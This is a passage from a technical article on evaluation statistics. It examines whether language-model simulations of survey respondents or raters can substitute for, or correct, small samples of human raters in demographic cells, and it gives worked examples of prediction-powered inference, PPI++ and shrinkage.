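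For each person, they found the simulated respondent whose answers were most similar. They took the distance that only 5% of people exceeded and divided it by the same distance between people and their nearest human neighbours. A result of 1 means that the simulated respondents represent the cell as well as another human sample would:

| | World Values Survey | American National Election Studies |
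|---|---|---|
| Six language models | 1.20 to 1.28 | 1.28 to 1.37 |
| Each answer drawn independently | 1.16 | 1.25 |
| Answers drawn with correlations between questions | 1.04 | 1.09 |

The two baselines in the lower rows had an advantage because Kumagae and Kaneko fitted them to the cell's own respondents. But when they fitted the baselines to 100 other members of the cell, the language models still did worse, except for one near tie. Stronger models and longer reasoning sometimes narrowly beat the independent answers but never the correlated ones.

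This result is weak evidence about whether a simulation beats four human raters, because nobody could fit these baselines to four people. The measure also applies to whole sets of answers, so a simulation can do badly on it even if its average for the cell is right. The result is more relevant to variation between raters. Three of the six models produced respondents who clustered around typical answers, leaving less typical people without a close match. Simulated raters are therefore a poor basis for estimating the standard deviation between raters or Krippendorff's alpha.

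An evaluator who only needs a cell's average may do better to ask the model for it directly than to simulate individuals. Gong, Sanders and Schneier (2026), in *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses*, compared the two methods using GPT-4o mini on 84 poll questions and 20 cells of race, gender and ideology. They simulated 20 individuals per cell, and separately asked the model what share of the cell would choose each answer. Asking directly came closer to the human distribution in 77% of the 1,680 combinations of question and cell, and the simulated individuals agreed with one another far too much. The cells were broad, with race recorded only as White or non-White, and the comparison did not include a simple statistical baseline.

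### Correcting the model with the cell's own raters

Prediction-powered inference combines a language model's ratings with human ones. The model rates every reply. The evaluator then estimates the model's average error from the replies that people also rated, and subtracts it from the model's average rating.

Suppose the invented filter has let through 10,000 replies, and four people from a cell have judged a random 100 of them. Their raw score is 0.30. The model's score is 0.22 on the same 100 replies and 0.20 on all 10,000. Its estimated error is 0.22 − 0.30 = −0.08, so the corrected score is

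0.20 − (−0.08) = 0.28.

This is lower than the raw score because, according to the model, the 100 replies were slightly worse than the rest.

If the evaluator only wants a score for those 100 replies, the model's predictions cancel out. The corrected score is 0.22 − (0.22 − 0.30) = 0.30, which is the raw score. The model adds information only about replies that nobody in the cell has judged, so it could not improve the cell scores in a full table of ratings such as DICES-350.

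### Why four raters are too few to correct it

The estimated error depends on which four people took part. If they happen to be 0.05 stricter than their cell as a whole, the model will look 0.05 more lenient than it is, and the corrected score will be 0.05 too high.

The raw score, as an estimate for all 10,000 replies, has a standard error of √(0.0025 + 0.0004) = 0.054. The first term comes from having only four raters and the second from having only 100 replies. A model that perfectly predicted which replies were worse would remove the second term, leaving a standard error of 0.050. The *t* interval around 0.28 would then run from about 0.12 to 0.44, however many replies the model rated.

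To reduce the first term, the model would have to predict which members of the cell are strict. It would need information beyond the crossed attributes, such as political views, for the four raters and for many other members who have rated nothing. The precision then depends on the variance of the prediction errors, which *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives as

*σ<sub>ε</sub>*² = *σ<sub>Y</sub>*² + *σ<sub>f</sub>*² − 2 Cov(*Y*, *f*),

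where *Y* is a rater's actual miss rate and *f* is the prediction. If both have a standard deviation of 0.10 and their correlation is 0.3, the result is 0.01 + 0.01 − 0.006 = 0.014. With four raters, the standard error is at least √(0.014/4) = 0.059, compared with 0.050 without the model. The correction has made the score less precise.

A newer version of the method, PPI++, gives the predictions a smaller weight when they are poor. But the evaluator has to estimate that weight from the same few raters. Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch*, proved that for data that follow a bell curve, PPI++ improves on human ratings alone only if the correlation is above

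1/√(*n* − 2),

where *n* is the number of people. The threshold is 0.21 for 25 raters, 0.35 for ten and 0.71 for four. At 0.71, the predictions would have to explain half the variation between people who already share every crossed attribute.

### A test on age groups

Mehrotra, Visokay and Gligorić (2026), in *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks*, applied this correction to demographic groups. They tested eight models, focusing on GPT-5.2, with 1,000 human ratings of how offensive Reddit comments were and 1,000 of how polite emails were. For each task, the correction could use about 200 of the human ratings to estimate each age group's average over all 1,000. One version sampled the 200 at random, and another sampled more from groups where the model was expected to do badly.

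The table gives averages over 20 trials. Coverage is for 95% intervals, averaged over three age groups, and errors are in percentage points:

| | Coverage | Average error | Error for ages 50+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Offensiveness** | | | |
| GPT-5.2 alone, three prompts | 12% to 53% | 14.2 to 20.1 | 24.5 to 28.4 |
| Corrected, random ratings | 95% | 3.9 | 5.6 |
| Corrected, targeted ratings | 95% | 6.0 | 5.2 |
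| **Politeness** | | | |
| GPT-5.2 alone, three prompts | 88% to 93% | 7.0 to 7.5 | 11.5 to 16.3 |
| Corrected, random ratings | 95% | 6.4 | 13.6 |
| Corrected, targeted ratings | 93% | 7.1 | 11.2 |

The correction worked well for offensiveness, where GPT-5.2 was badly biased and the random version had about 22 ratings from people aged 50 or over. For politeness, the random version had only about nine ratings from that group, and its error for the group was 13.6 points, worse than the 11.5 points for GPT-5.2 with a plain prompt and no correction. Targeting raised the number of ratings to about 12 and the error fell to 11.2 points, roughly the same as with no correction.

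High coverage was easier to reach in this test because the target for people over 50 was the average of only about 46 politeness ratings, including those used in the correction. The intervals therefore did not have to account for uncertainty about which older people took part. The comparison also lacks a baseline with human ratings alone, so it doesn't show whether adding GPT-5.2's ratings improved the estimates. Mehrotra and colleagues treated gender, age and education separately and left combinations of them to future work.

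### Cells with few raters and cells with none

When a cell has a few raters, an evaluator could use a language model's simulated score as the prediction in shrinkage. *Prediction-Powered Adaptive Shrinkage Estimation* (2025) describes an algorithm that corrects the model's score in each group and then shrinks the corrected scores toward their average. An evaluator could instead use the larger cells to remove the model's average error, then shrink each cell's raw score toward the model's adjusted score for that cell.

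The simulated score then has to be more accurate than the additive prediction, which needs no language model. In the running example, true scores differ from their additive predictions by a standard deviation of 0.02. If the language model's errors had a standard deviation of 0.04 across cells, its score would be a worse target for shrinkage than the additive prediction. None of these studies compared simulated scores with additive predictions.

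An evaluator could make that comparison with DIVE by hiding one cell's ratings, predicting its score both with the model and by addition, checking each prediction against the hidden ratings, and repeating this for all 30 cells. A check against the whole rater pool would not be enough. In simulations by Omar and colleagues, a model that faithfully followed the smaller of two groups rarely passed a test against all annotators pooled together, while a model that ignored that group passed.

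A cell without raters has no data for correcting the model, so the evaluator has to assume that the model's errors there resemble its errors in other cells. If those errors have a standard deviation of 0.04, a simulated score of 0.20 is consistent with a miss rate from about 0.12 to 0.28. Even that range may be too narrow for a cell unlike the others. The evidence does not support publishing the simulated score as the cell's score. It could help the evaluator decide which empty cell to recruit raters for first, since the new ratings would soon show whether it was wrong.
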